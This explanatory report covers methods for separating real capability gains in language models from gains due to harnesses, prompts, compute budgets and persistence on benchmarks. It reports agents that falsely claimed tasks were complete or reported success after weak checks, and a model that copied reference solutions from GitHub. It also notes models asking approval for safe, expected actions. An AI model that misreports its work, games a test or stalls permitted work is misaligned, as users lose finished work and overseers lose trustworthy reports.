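# Telling capability gains from fine-tuning, steering and prompting in language models

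## What a language model system is made of and why one can seem stronger than another

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Companies rarely sell the network alone. A chatbot or coding agent combines it with written instructions, software tools and a limit on computing time. The network itself has been through several kinds of training, each with its own data and aim. Developers, customers and safety testers compare these systems mostly by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the answers.

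A higher score does not by itself show that a new system has a more capable model, though people usually conclude that it does. Any of the layers may have changed, and often several change at once. *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (Mullen and Gunderman, 2026) describes developers who watch a benchmark score move by a few percentage points and have no idea why. Finding the cause has become harder lately. Improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from later training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from model size alone, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts.

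### The parts, in the order developers add them

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer trains the network to predict enormous amounts of general text. This sets most of what the model knows and the general ability that everything later draws on. *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), Microsoft AI's technical report on the model of the same name, gives 30 trillion tokens of pretraining and a further 3.55 trillion of mid-training. The result is a base model. According to the report, these two stages supply broad knowledge but leave open how the model should behave, how it should handle long tasks and how much computation it should spend on an answer. All of these can change later without the model learning any new facts.

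Mid-training continues to train the model to predict text, but on a smaller and more specialised dataset. It can improve the model's mathematics, coding and reasoning, and lengthen its context window, which is the amount of text it can handle at once (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*). The term has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) proposes using it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, usually one with less data than pretraining and more than post-training.

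Small choices in mid-training can change a final score considerably. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), researchers gave one starting model 100 billion tokens of mid-training in two versions, followed by identical supervised fine-tuning. The versions differed only in whether the model also learned to predict the text that software tools sent back. The version that did scored about 10 points lower on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. Someone who saw only the two final scores might well have credited the better one to a stronger base model. Mid-training data also often includes text in the format of instructions and replies, so a model released as "base" may already have seen a good deal of assistant-style work.

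Post-training covers all training after that and mainly uses two methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example answers. This can change the format and manner of its answers and the methods it uses, and with enough examples it can teach the model new material. In reinforcement learning (RL), the developer scores the model's own attempts and makes the better ones more likely. This can turn an occasional success into a regular one and change how long the model works before it answers. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* compares these methods to ways of learning chess. SFT is like imitating a stronger player's games, which shows the learner excellent moves but in positions a novice seldom reaches. RL is like playing without a coach, which gives the learner feedback on their own positions but only one result per game.

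Microsoft AI's recipe shows how RL works in practice. The model makes 128 attempts at a problem, and a checker gives each attempt a reward R. Training then raises or lowers the probability of attempt *i* according to its advantage over the group:

A_i = (R_i − mean of R) / standard deviation of R

If all 128 attempts fail, there is nothing to compare, so the model learns nothing from that group. The engineers therefore keep only problems on which between 10% and 80% of attempts succeed. At any moment, the training uses problems that the model already solves sometimes, though harder ones enter the range as the model improves. Researchers still disagree about whether such training is elicitation (making the model reliable at what it could already do) or capability creation (enabling it to do something new).

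The order "SFT, then RL" is a simplification. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model, describes that order with a round of preference tuning (training on pairs of better and worse answers) in between. Microsoft AI instead trained three specialist models with RL, merged them by SFT on their outputs and finished with a short run of RL. Interconnects, a newsletter on model training, reports that Nemotron 3 Ultra, a June 2026 model, went through two rounds of distillation (training one model on the outputs or token probabilities of another) from more than ten teacher models.

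The remaining parts don't change the network's weights, which are its learned numbers. A system prompt is instructions placed before the user's message, and it can change tone, rules and thoroughness. The harness is the software that calls the model, carries out its tool requests, feeds back the results and determines when to stop, so it can change which actions are possible and how long a run lasts. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* points out that two products with the same model can feel completely different for this reason. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says that a test of an agent evaluates "the harness and the model working together".

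In one trial, an engineer at Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.5 to build a program for making retro video games, once on its own and once inside a harness with separate planning, building and checking agents. The game from the first run did not respond to the controls. The engineer could play the game from the harness run, but that run cost more than 20 times as much. The trial used one prompt and one judge, so it shows that a harness can matter but not how much it helps on average.

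Part of that cost was inference compute, the computation used while a model answers. More of it allows longer reasoning or more attempts. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite a sampling technique that let a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model perform about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. But more compute does not always help. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, however large a budget it had for summarising its earlier work and continuing.

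### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Suppose a coding agent is asked to repair a shop's checkout page, which has a fault spanning two files. The agent finds the fault, corrects the first file, summarizes its progress and ends the run. The page still fails its tests, so the benchmark records a zero. If a user then typed "please finish the job", the agent would complete the repair within ten minutes. It was able to do the repair but tended to stop early. An agent that was no more skilled but had more persistence (the tendency to keep working) would have scored full marks.

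Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, model this distinction mathematically. For a capability, the chance of success always rises with ability θ, along an S-shaped curve σ(a(θ − b)), where b is the difficulty of the task and a sets the curve's steepness. For a tendency, they multiply a rising curve by a falling one, so that success is most likely within a band and less likely on either side. Persistence fits this pattern, since an agent with too little leaves the checkout page broken and one with too much may rewrite files that worked. In their experiments on six model families, capability and tendency together predicted results better than either did alone.

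Early stopping happens in real products. *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (Cognition, 2025) describes a model that took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete as it neared the apparent end of its context window, even with plenty of room left. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, put reminders at both the start and the end of the prompt. It also switched on a million-token window while capping use at 200,000 tokens, and the model went back to working normally without any change to its weights.

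Anthropic's engineer found the same habit in Sonnet 4.5 and designed the harness to compensate with periodic fresh starts. Opus 4.5 largely lacked the habit, so the engineer removed the fresh starts. If we simply compared the two models on long tasks, we would credit Opus 4.5 with the whole difference, including any part that a few reminders to Sonnet 4.5 could have closed. Habit and ability are sometimes harder to tell apart, because models also lose track of a long task as their context fills up. That is a limit of ability, but a run that ends because of it can look much like one that ended out of habit.

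Harness design makes the confusion worse. In Microsoft AI's training loop, a run ends when the model stops requesting tools or reaches its limit on steps, text or time. The run therefore ends the same way whether the model has finished a repair or written a summary too early.

### Counting attempts: pass@1 and pass@k

A model's answers vary from run to run, so researchers report chances of success. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt at a problem succeeds, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts does, in both cases averaged over the problems in the benchmark. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the usual estimator. For each problem, draw n attempts, with n at least as large as k, and count the c successes. Then

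pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no success.

Suppose an agent tries a repair ten times and succeeds twice. Its pass@1 is 1 − 8/10, or 0.2. There are 120 ways to pick three attempts out of ten, and 56 of them contain only failures, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 0.53. Chen and colleagues reject the simpler formula 1 − (1 − 0.2)³, which gives 0.49, because its estimates are too low on average.

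Their paper also happens to contain a good miniature of the whole problem. A GPT model with 12 billion parameters solved none of their 164 programming problems at the first attempt. These are the scores that versions of the same size reached as the researchers added things:

| What the researchers added | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Training on public code | 28.8% |
| Further fine-tuning on correct, self-contained functions | 37.7% |
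| 100 attempts, submitting the one the model rated most probable | 44.5% |
| 100 attempts, with unit tests to pick a correct one | 77.5% |

The last two gains involved no training. The difference between them also shows that pass@k can be misleading, because it assumes a perfect checker. A user with no tests to run gets a result closer to the third row.

A model that seems unable to solve a problem on a single attempt may still solve it when given many. Chen and colleagues describe one problem that their model solved with probability 0.005, which gives about a 39% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts. Even a long run of failures doesn't prove that the true success rate is zero. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) reports that after no successes in 128 attempts, the 95% confidence interval still extends to about 3/128, or 2.3%. A model with that success rate would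 have roughly a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in its next 100 attempts. The task may also be broken, which is usually the case when a frontier model fails it 100 times out of 100, according to Anthropic's guide to evaluations.

*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) states that the estimator requires independent attempts and an n that is reasonably large relative to k. Scores also depend on sampling settings. For one small model, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature (which controls how random each token choice is) was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, so a setting that suits one measure can lower the score on the other.

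### Rival explanations and the tests that remove them

Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that a benchmark score is an inference about ability and should not pass for a direct measurement of it. They write the score on question *i* as

φ_i = θ_i + s(x_i) + r(h) + g(c) + … + ε_i

Here θ is the ability the tester wants to measure. The next three terms are shifts caused by the phrasing of the question, by sampling settings such as temperature, and by context such as the system prompt. The dots stand for other influences, and ε is random noise. Averaging over more questions reduces the noise, but it doesn't remove a shift that goes in the same direction across the whole benchmark.

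For two models, this leaves a list of suspects besides a stronger base. Testers can take them in order of cost.

| Rival explanation of the higher score | Test that removes it | What the test requires |
|---|---|---|
| A better prompt, better tools or more computation | Run both models with the same ones | Access to both models |
| More persistence | Record when each model stops, and push the early stopper to go on | Logs of full runs |
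| A useful behaviour that the weaker model has but seldom shows | Activation steering: add a chosen vector to its internal activations | The weaker model's weights |
| Better example answers in post-training | Fine-tune the weaker model on the stronger one's outputs | Those outputs and a training run |
| A different trained character, with different working habits | Train that character into the weaker model | Character data and a training run |
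| More or better RL | Give the weaker model comparable RL, and compare pass@k before and after | Many samples and a large training run |

Changing a lower layer of the system, such as the model's weights, takes far more time and computation than changing an upper one, such as the prompt. Thinking Machines quotes 17,920 GPU hours for the RL stage of a Qwen model with only 8 billion parameters, while a new system prompt takes a few minutes of typing and another run of the benchmark.

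A common measure for these tests is the share of the gap recovered. If the older model scores 40, the newer one 60, and the newer one's prompt lifts the older model to 45, the prompt has recovered a quarter of the gap. Any gap that remains after every test is the best evidence for a stronger base model. The shares need not add up to the whole gap, because the parts interact. Goemans and colleagues suggest, for example, that elaborate harnesses help more when the model inside is already highly competent.

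### Why the cause matters

The source of a lead matters partly because it affects how easily rivals can copy it. If the lead comes from the harness, they can copy it at almost no cost once they know the recipe. If it comes from inference compute, GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* argues that having the weights matters somewhat less and access to computing power matters more. Rivals may be able to copy a lead from post-training through distillation, though Microsoft AI's engineers say that ability acquired this way isn't robust enough for long RL runs. They have some stake in that view, since they built their own model without distilling anyone else's. A lead from pretraining is the most expensive to match.

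Safety testing also depends on the answer. Developers test a model before release with the harness and budget available at the time. If the model fails a dangerous task only because it stopped early, or because nobody had yet written the right harness, the test understates the danger, and outsiders may later get it to succeed without access to the training process. Goemans and colleagues therefore want testers to ask what an actor with given resources could get out of a model over a given time. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that pre-release tests often overstate how useful a system is in practice, because they leave out much of the complexity of real work.

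The same question matters when forecasting the next release. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* reports that the average score of OLMoE, a small open model, rose from 35 to 48 with most of its pretraining unchanged. The essay compares this to a Formula 1 team making its car faster over a season while keeping the same chassis. Such gains can come quickly because the base model already exists, but they are poor evidence of how much a new, larger base model will add or when it will arrive.

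## Giving both models the same prompt, tools and computing budget

The easiest test is to rerun the benchmark with the same prompt, tools and computing budget for both models. Any outsider with paid access to both can do this.

The tester first records each model's full setup: the system prompt, the harness and its version, the tools, the reasoning setting (how much the model should think before it answers), the sampling temperature, and the limits on tokens, time and memory. The tester then runs each model in both setups. In the earlier example, the older model scores 40 in its own setup and 45 in the newer model's. The newer model scores 60 in its own setup and might score 52 in the older model's.

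| | Older setup | Newer setup |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 40 | 45 |
| Newer model | 52 | 60 |

The newer setup raises the older model's score by 5 points and the newer model's by 8. The newer model leads by 12 points in the older setup and 15 in the newer one. Product launches often report only the 40 and the 60, which are not enough to work out any of these differences. The extra 3 points come from the combination of model and setup, and dividing them between the two takes a separate calculation.

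### Matching the budgets

Equal budgets are hard to arrange because harnesses use tokens at very different rates. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) ran the open-weight model Kimi K3 on 642 coding tasks in several harnesses. It solved 97.5% in one harness and 96.0% in another, a difference within the noise, but used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in the first and 1.3 million in the second. A tight token limit could have made the first harness look much worse. Testers should therefore plot the score against tokens or cost, because a single score depends on the limit they set.

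METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares harnesses while keeping each model's token budget fixed. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is roughly how long a human expert takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. Sceptics had suggested that METR's plain harnesses made models look weaker than they are in commercial coding products. To test this, METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 with 8 million tokens in both ReAct, a simple loop of acting and reading the result, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product. It ran GPT-5 with 16 million tokens in both OpenAI's Codex and Triframe, a METR harness in which several copies of the model propose and rate each action.

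Claude Code did not do significantly better than ReAct, nor did Codex do significantly better than Triframe. When METR resampled its results at random, Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of samples and Codex in 14.5%. METR then plotted each agent's score at every level of token use, counting unfinished runs as failures. A curve that is still climbing at the limit suggests that the agent needed more tokens. The curve for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code had not clearly flattened, so METR repeated that measurement with 32 million tokens, and the time horizon barely changed. METR also read transcripts of surprising failures and found that the scoring code had rejected some correct answers because of stray spaces.

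Testers can't see some of the limits that hosting companies place on a model. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that some companies hosting open models cut answers off below the length they advertise. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss 120B needs more than 32,000 tokens to run GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, properly, and several hosts allow less. Another host never received the reasoning setting, so the model performed the same at low, medium and high effort. In each case, a tester would mistake a hosting fault for a weakness in the model.

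Memory and processor limits also matter when an agent installs and runs software. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, engineers ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, with the same Claude model and harness under six resource settings. The score was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with the strictest one. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the extra resources mostly prevented crashes on tasks that the model would have failed anyway. Beyond that, they let the model solve more tasks, for example by installing large software packages. On one statistics task, some models install a whole data-science toolkit and run out of memory, while others write the mathematics themselves, so a memory limit favors the second approach. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench have since used Anthropic's method to set the limits for version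 4.0.

Internet access may be the most important tool to match. While repairing the original SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that one frontier model had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model still solved only 237 of those tasks. If a rival model had run offline, the other 114 would have looked like evidence of the first model's superior coding ability.

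### How many runs a comparison needs

Even with everything matched, the same model gets a different score each time. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three open models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, ten times for each combination of two harnesses and two temperatures, for 60,000 task attempts in all. With nothing changed between runs, scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to 0, which in theory makes a model give the same output every time, did not help. Two attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and led to different solutions.

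Suppose a score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points from run to run, which is typical of their results. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2, or about 2.1 points, so a gap of up to about 4 points could be due to chance. With ten runs of each model, the standard deviation of the difference between their averages falls to about 0.7 points, and a gap of 1.5 points starts to be evidence of a real difference. These figures cover only the randomness between runs, and using a different set of tasks would add more variation.

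Results on small benchmarks are much less reliable. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports results on 15 tasks from tau-bench, a simulation of customer service. Changing one harness setting moved GPT-4o's average score by up to 0.267, or four tasks, but noise from running each task only once was 0.133, or two tasks. Scores on a single task can vary even more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a model scored 0 on one run of an office workflow and 0.679 on another, from an identical starting state.

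Sampling settings can reverse a conclusion about training. One of the models that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, DeepSWE-preview, is a version of Qwen3-32B with further training for coding. At the recommended temperatures, and in the harness in which its developers had trained it, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks and Qwen3-32B solved 23.9%. At temperature 0 in the same harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 19.2% and Qwen3-32B solved 22.3%. Although the second comparison used the same settings for both models, it would have made the extra training look harmful.

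### One common harness or the best for each model

A tester can give every model the same harness or give each one the harness that suits it best. Epoch AI recommends a standard harness for comparing models, and leading commercial products for finding out what frontier models can do. The Center for AI Safety uses a standard harness for its public dashboard, as it explains in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. *Claw-Eval* (2026) also uses a standard harness, with no prompt, wrapper or retry rule for any particular model. To check whether its tool format favored Claude models, *Claw-Eval* counted how many tool requests the format rejected from each model. Three models from other companies had fewer rejections than Claude Sonnet 4.6.

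That check is worth copying, because a common harness can still favour one model. Bjarnason and colleagues' data include an example. In nano-agent, a minimal harness they built and in which none of the models had trained, the coding model Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of tasks and DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4%, a gap of 32 points. In R2E-Gym, where DeepSWE-preview had trained, the two models were almost level, at 34.9% and 34.4%.

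Choosing the best harness for each model avoids that problem, but the scores then partly reflect how well each harness was engineered. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. If a rival company's product had a weaker harness, up to 9.5 points of the gap between the two could come from the harnesses. Engineers who adjust a harness for each model while watching its benchmark score may also fit the harness to the test.

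Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, give the problem a mathematical form. They analysed about 30,000 agent runs on nine benchmarks and asked how well a ranking of models would hold up with new tasks and new harnesses. Their measure runs from 0 to 1:

reliability = V_model / (V_model + V_model×task / T + V_model×harness / H + V_rest / (T × H))

Here V_model is the variance between models that is consistent across tasks and harnesses. The next two variances measure how much the differences between models change with the task and with the harness, and V_rest is the remaining variance. T is the number of tasks and H is the number of harnesses. As T grows, two of the terms in the denominator shrink towards zero, but only adding harnesses reduces V_model×harness / H.

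Reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for fixed pairs of model and harness, but only between 0.148 and 0.841 for the underlying models. The lowest value came from Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, where an unlimited supply of similar tasks would have raised it only to 0.153. These estimates are rough because six of the nine benchmarks had data from just two harnesses, but it is still sound advice to compare models in several harnesses and report how much their order changes. A buyer who wants one finished product can test only that product's model and harness together.

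### How far a harness moves one model

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, collects scores for the same model in different harnesses. The table shows the highest and lowest scores for two older models, along with results from the more recent comparisons.

| Model | Benchmark | Lowest score | Highest score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | SWE-bench Verified | 23.2% | 38.8% | *From Question Answering to Task Completion* |
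| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench Verified | 33.6% | 53.6% | *From Question Answering to Task Completion* |
| Devstral-2 | SWE-bench Verified | 34.9% | 63.5% | Bjarnason and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-bench Pro | 45.9% | 55.4% | *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* |
| Inkling | SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 84.1% | 91.6% | Dan and colleagues |
| Kimi K3 | SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 96.0% | 97.7% | Dan and colleagues |
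| GLM-5.3 | SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 95.6% | 96.6% | Dan and colleagues |

Stronger models generally vary less across harnesses in the table, and Epoch AI also finds that weaker models are more sensitive to the harness. But the score of a model that solves 96% of a benchmark has almost no room to vary, so the bottom rows would show small ranges even if the harness mattered a great deal on harder work. Devstral-2 also doesn't fit the trend. It was among the best open models when Bjarnason and colleagues tested it, yet it has the widest range in the table.

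METR's null result for Opus 4.5 also seems to clash with the 9.5 points in the table. The tasks were different, and METR's estimates of time horizon are uncertain enough to hide a moderate effect. METR also gave both harnesses the same number of tokens, while scores gathered from different leaderboards may come from runs with different token budgets. METR suggests another reason, which is that Claude Code and Codex are mostly meant for work with a person who checks in, and its tests have no such person. GPT-5 in Codex would finish by offering to do more, even though no one was there to reply.

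The survey's figures also allow a rough estimate of how much of the gap between an older and a newer model a better harness can close. In one harness, SWE-agent with added tools, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49.0% and Claude Opus 4 scored 73.2%, a gap of 24.2 points. The older model's best harness raised its score to 53.6%, closing 4.6 points, or 19% of the gap. If the older model had started in its worst harness, at 33.6%, switching to its best would have appeared to close about half the gap to 73.2%. The scores come from different teams, probably with unequal budgets, so the 19% is only an illustration.

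### Three reminders for GPT-4.1

A few sentences of prompt can sometimes raise a score as much as a new harness. The *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide*, which OpenAI released with the model in 2025, recommends that developers building agents put three reminders in the system prompt. The model should keep going until it has completely resolved the user's request, look things up with its tools instead of guessing when it is unsure, and plan before each tool call and reflect afterwards. Together, these reminders raised OpenAI's internal score on SWE-bench Verified by close to 20%.

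OpenAI doesn't specify whether the reminders raised the score by 20 percentage points or by a fifth. Its *GPT-4.1* announcement reports a score of 54.6%, which is 21.4 points above GPT-4o's 33.2%. Assuming the internal score with the reminders was about the same as the published one, a 20-point gain would mean that GPT-4.1 scored about 35% without them, barely above GPT-4o, and that the reminders accounted for over 90% of its lead. A gain of a fifth would mean that they added about 9 points, or a little over 40% of the lead.

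Neither figure shows whether GPT-4o could have caught up with the same three reminder sentences, because OpenAI did not report GPT-4o's score with them. OpenAI says it trained GPT-4.1 to follow instructions more closely and literally than earlier models, which tended to infer what the user wanted. If GPT-4o would have gained less from the reminders, then some of GPT-4.1's gain from them is due to that training.

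OpenAI credited the result to the three reminders jointly, though it is often attributed to persistence alone. OpenAI separately found that prompting the model to plan explicitly raised the score by 4%. Subtracting that from 20% would not give the combined effect of the other two reminders, since an agent that plans better may also be less likely to stop early. To separate the effects, OpenAI would have had to test each reminder alone and in combination.

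OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls the benchmark increasingly contaminated, meaning that models may have seen its tasks in training. Contamination is a bigger concern for the comparison with GPT-4o than for the effect of the reminders, because GPT-4.1 had the same training with and without them.

### Prompts that suit only one model

OpenAI still suggests prompt wording to keep its models from stopping early. For GPT-5.1, it suggested stressing persistence and completeness. *Using GPT-6.2*, OpenAI's guide for its current models, warns that GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. The suggested prompt tells the model to take such steps itself and to stop only for a real obstacle, a decision that belongs to the user, a significant change in scope or an irreversible action. This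 wording is more careful than the 2025 reminder, which did not mention permission. OpenAI gives no scores with and without the new wording, so the guide is evidence that the habit exists but not of how much it lowers scores.

Other advice has moved towards shorter prompts. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* reports that leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% and cut token use by 41–66% in a sample of internal coding tests. OpenAI also found that repeating instructions such as "ask first" could make the model request approval for safe, expected actions. An old prompt, rather than the model itself, can therefore cause an early stop. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says old prompts are holding GPT-5.5 back*, OpenAI advised developers using GPT-5.5 to start again from the smallest prompt that works rather than carry over old ones.

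If a tester gives GPT-5.6 a long prompt that engineers tuned for an older model, the newer model may look worse than it is. A shorter prompt tuned for GPT-5.6 may leave out a reminder that the older model needs. Both tests are fair in the sense that the two models receive identical text. Testing each model with each prompt at least reveals the problem, because each model will do best with its own prompt.

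In *How System Prompts Define Agent Behavior*, Breunig and a co-author at the software company nilenso ran Opus 4.5 in the Claude Code harness on SWE-bench Pro problems, once with Claude Code's own system prompt and once with the prompt from another vendor's agent, Codex. The model's approach changed immediately. With the Codex prompt, it read the documentation first, aimed to understand the whole problem and then wrote the solution once, whereas with Claude Code's prompt it tried something, saw what broke and fixed it.

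It also solved every problem with both prompts. The essay concludes that a system prompt determines whether an agent performs as well as its model allows, but the experiment can't support that, because there were no failures. Detecting an effect on success would have required problems that the model solves only some of the time. The swap does show that the system prompt alone can change how an agent works so much that a user might well guess the model had changed.

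The experiment also depended on copies of prompts that people had extracted from the products. These copies may be incomplete, since many harnesses assemble the system prompt from pieces for each task. Vendors can also change the hidden text at any time. In April 2026, after several weeks of internal testing had found no harm, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final answer. Engineers then ran a wider set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to see what each one did, and found a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. The company removed the line after four days.

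A month earlier, Anthropic had lowered Claude Code's default reasoning setting from high to medium, and users soon complained that the product seemed less intelligent. The model's weights had not changed, and developers who called the model directly saw no difference. Anyone who compares models through a finished product should record the date and product version, and preferably repeat the comparison by calling the models directly.

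Prompt wording now seems to matter less on plain question-answering. Epoch AI ran gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond with several prompts and temperatures and got average scores from 74% to 80%. Scores varied about as much across repeated runs with one fixed setup, so the experiment found no clear effect of wording. An agent has far more opportunities than a model answering a question to act on an instruction about when to stop or what to check.

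### Letting software write the prompt

A fairer way to find the best prompt for each model is to automate the search. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) built a program that does this and compared it with RL. The program starts with a short prompt and runs the system on a few training examples. A language model then reads the full record of these runs, including feedback such as error messages, and rewrites part of the prompt. If the new prompt scores better on the same examples, the program keeps it and scores it on a larger set. For the next round, the program picks from the prompts that scored best on at least one example, which helps preserve tricks that work in only a few unusual cases.

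One task was answering questions that require facts from more than one document. The starting prompt for the second search was a one-line request for a query. The final prompt was a page long and included specific advice, such as to search for the wider region if the question was about that region but the first document gave the population of a small parish.

With Qwen3 8B, a small open model, optimised prompts beat RL by an average of 6% across six tasks, and by up to 20%. The RL runs used 24,000 attempts, while the prompt search needed as few as about 700. On these tasks, then, the original model could achieve much of RL's improvement with better prompts.

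The comparison wasn't quite even, since the program writing the prompt could read error messages while RL received only a score. Some of the gain may have come from facts about the task that the program found and added to the prompt. The RL run was also small, at 24,000 attempts. Agrawal and colleagues cite others that used hundreds of thousands, and a page of instructions may not match the results of runs that large.

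To compare two models, a tester could use the same program to search for a prompt for each, with an equal number of attempts, and then score both on tasks that weren't used in the search. This removes the advantage a model gets when its engineers spend longer on its prompt. A model that is better at following long instructions will still gain more from a good prompt, as GPT-4.1 may have done with its three reminders.

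## Measuring how long a model keeps working on a task

Two models with the same prompt, tools and budget can do very different amounts of work, because each can stop before the budget runs out. Early stops are common even among frontier models. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 665 runs of seven models, all in the same harness, on AutoLab, a set of 36 research-engineering tasks with budgets of 2 to 12 hours. In 66% of the runs the agent ended the run itself, at a median of 32% of the budget. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped at a median of 21%. In 87% of these early stops the agent claimed that the work was complete. The agent checked the clock in only 10% of all runs.

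To estimate how many points a run missed by stopping before the deadline, Zheng and colleagues compared it with other runs of the same model on the same task that had a similar score when it stopped and were still going. By the deadline, those runs had gained another 4.8 points out of 100 on average. On FrontierSWE, a set of software tasks with a 20-hour limit, they gained another 7.2. The agents that kept going may have had a more promising idea left to try, so these figures could overstate what the stopped runs would have gained.

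The same data let them split a model's progress over time into two parts:

rise in average score = share of runs still working × progress of those runs

If 40% of runs are still going and they gain 5 points an hour, the average across all runs rises by 2 points an hour. The two models that stopped earliest gained the least of the seven per hour of budget but the most per hour of actual work, so a tester who looked only at the full budget would have judged them the weakest.

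### Telling an early stop from a lack of skill

*Push Your Agent* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines early stopping for tasks with a countable goal, such as finding 50 files of a certain kind. A checker counts the distinct valid items. If the agent claims to be done before the count reaches 50, that is a false completion. If it stops short of 50 without claiming to be done, or hands the task back to the user with a question, that is premature stopping.

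Counting only one kind of stopping can badly mislead a tester. *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), which asks agents to build a whole code repository from a written description, counts declaring the work finished within 100 turns as an early stop. GPT-5 did this in only 13.4% of tasks, which makes it look fairly persistent. But in 84.5% of tasks it never declared the work finished, and it tended to stop and wait for user guidance.

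An agent can also stop early for reasons other than poor persistence. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that handle cases on behalf of patients, 71% of the 1,053 incomplete runs ended because the agent declared itself finished while required work remained. The main cause was that the agents had not found the steps the case needed. Two models could usually carry out a safe plan when they did not have to find it themselves. *DeployBench* (2026), which asks agents to get research software running, reports that 102 of 181 failed runs ended because the agent chose to stop. In 60 of those, the agent reported success, often after running a weaker check than the benchmark's. Telling such an agent to keep going would help only if that led it to run a better check.

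A tester therefore needs several measures together.

| Measure | What it shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| How each run ended (claim of completion, question to the user, limit reached) | How often the model stops early | The agent may have stopped because it was stuck |
| Tool calls per run | How much work the agent did | Repeated and pointless calls count too |
| Share of runs with a valid submission | Whether the work produced something usable | A barely valid answer counts as much as an excellent one |
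| Score after each instruction to continue | When further pushing stops helping | The score can only rise if the tester keeps the best answer so far |
| Score after a control message with no instruction | Whether the instruction matters or just the extra turn | Even an empty message may hint that something is wrong |

A simpler precaution, used in *UltraHorizon* (2025), is to score each model twice, once letting it stop after any number of steps and once requiring a fixed number.

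### Ten hard problems and up to six re-sends

In *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) at NAVER AI Lab, part of a South Korean internet company, used most of these measures in one experiment. They gave ten NP-hard problems to three open models: GLM-4.7-Flash, Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-20b. Nobody knows a method that always finds the best answer to an NP-hard problem quickly. One example is planning the shortest route through many cities. For many of these problems, checking that an answer obeys the rules is much easier than finding a very good one.

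Some of the 540 episodes used an unmodified standard harness. In the others, the researchers added an instruction to the task telling the agent to complete it, much like OpenAI's reminder for GPT-4.1. Whenever the agent tried to stop before meeting the goal, the harness also sent a message telling it to reread the request and keep going, up to six times per episode.

| | Standard harness | With the line, before any re-send | With the line and up to six re-sends |
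|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls per episode | 12.8 | | 32.5 |
| Episodes with a valid solution | 60.0% | | 78.9% |
| Solution quality | 0.628 | 0.650 | 0.780 |

The line accounts for 0.022 (14%) of the total 0.152 rise in quality, and the re-sends account for the other 0.130 (86%). The gains levelled off by the fourth re-send, so the last two used more computation for almost no improvement. The researchers did not test re-sends without the line, so these shares apply only to re-sends added on top of it.

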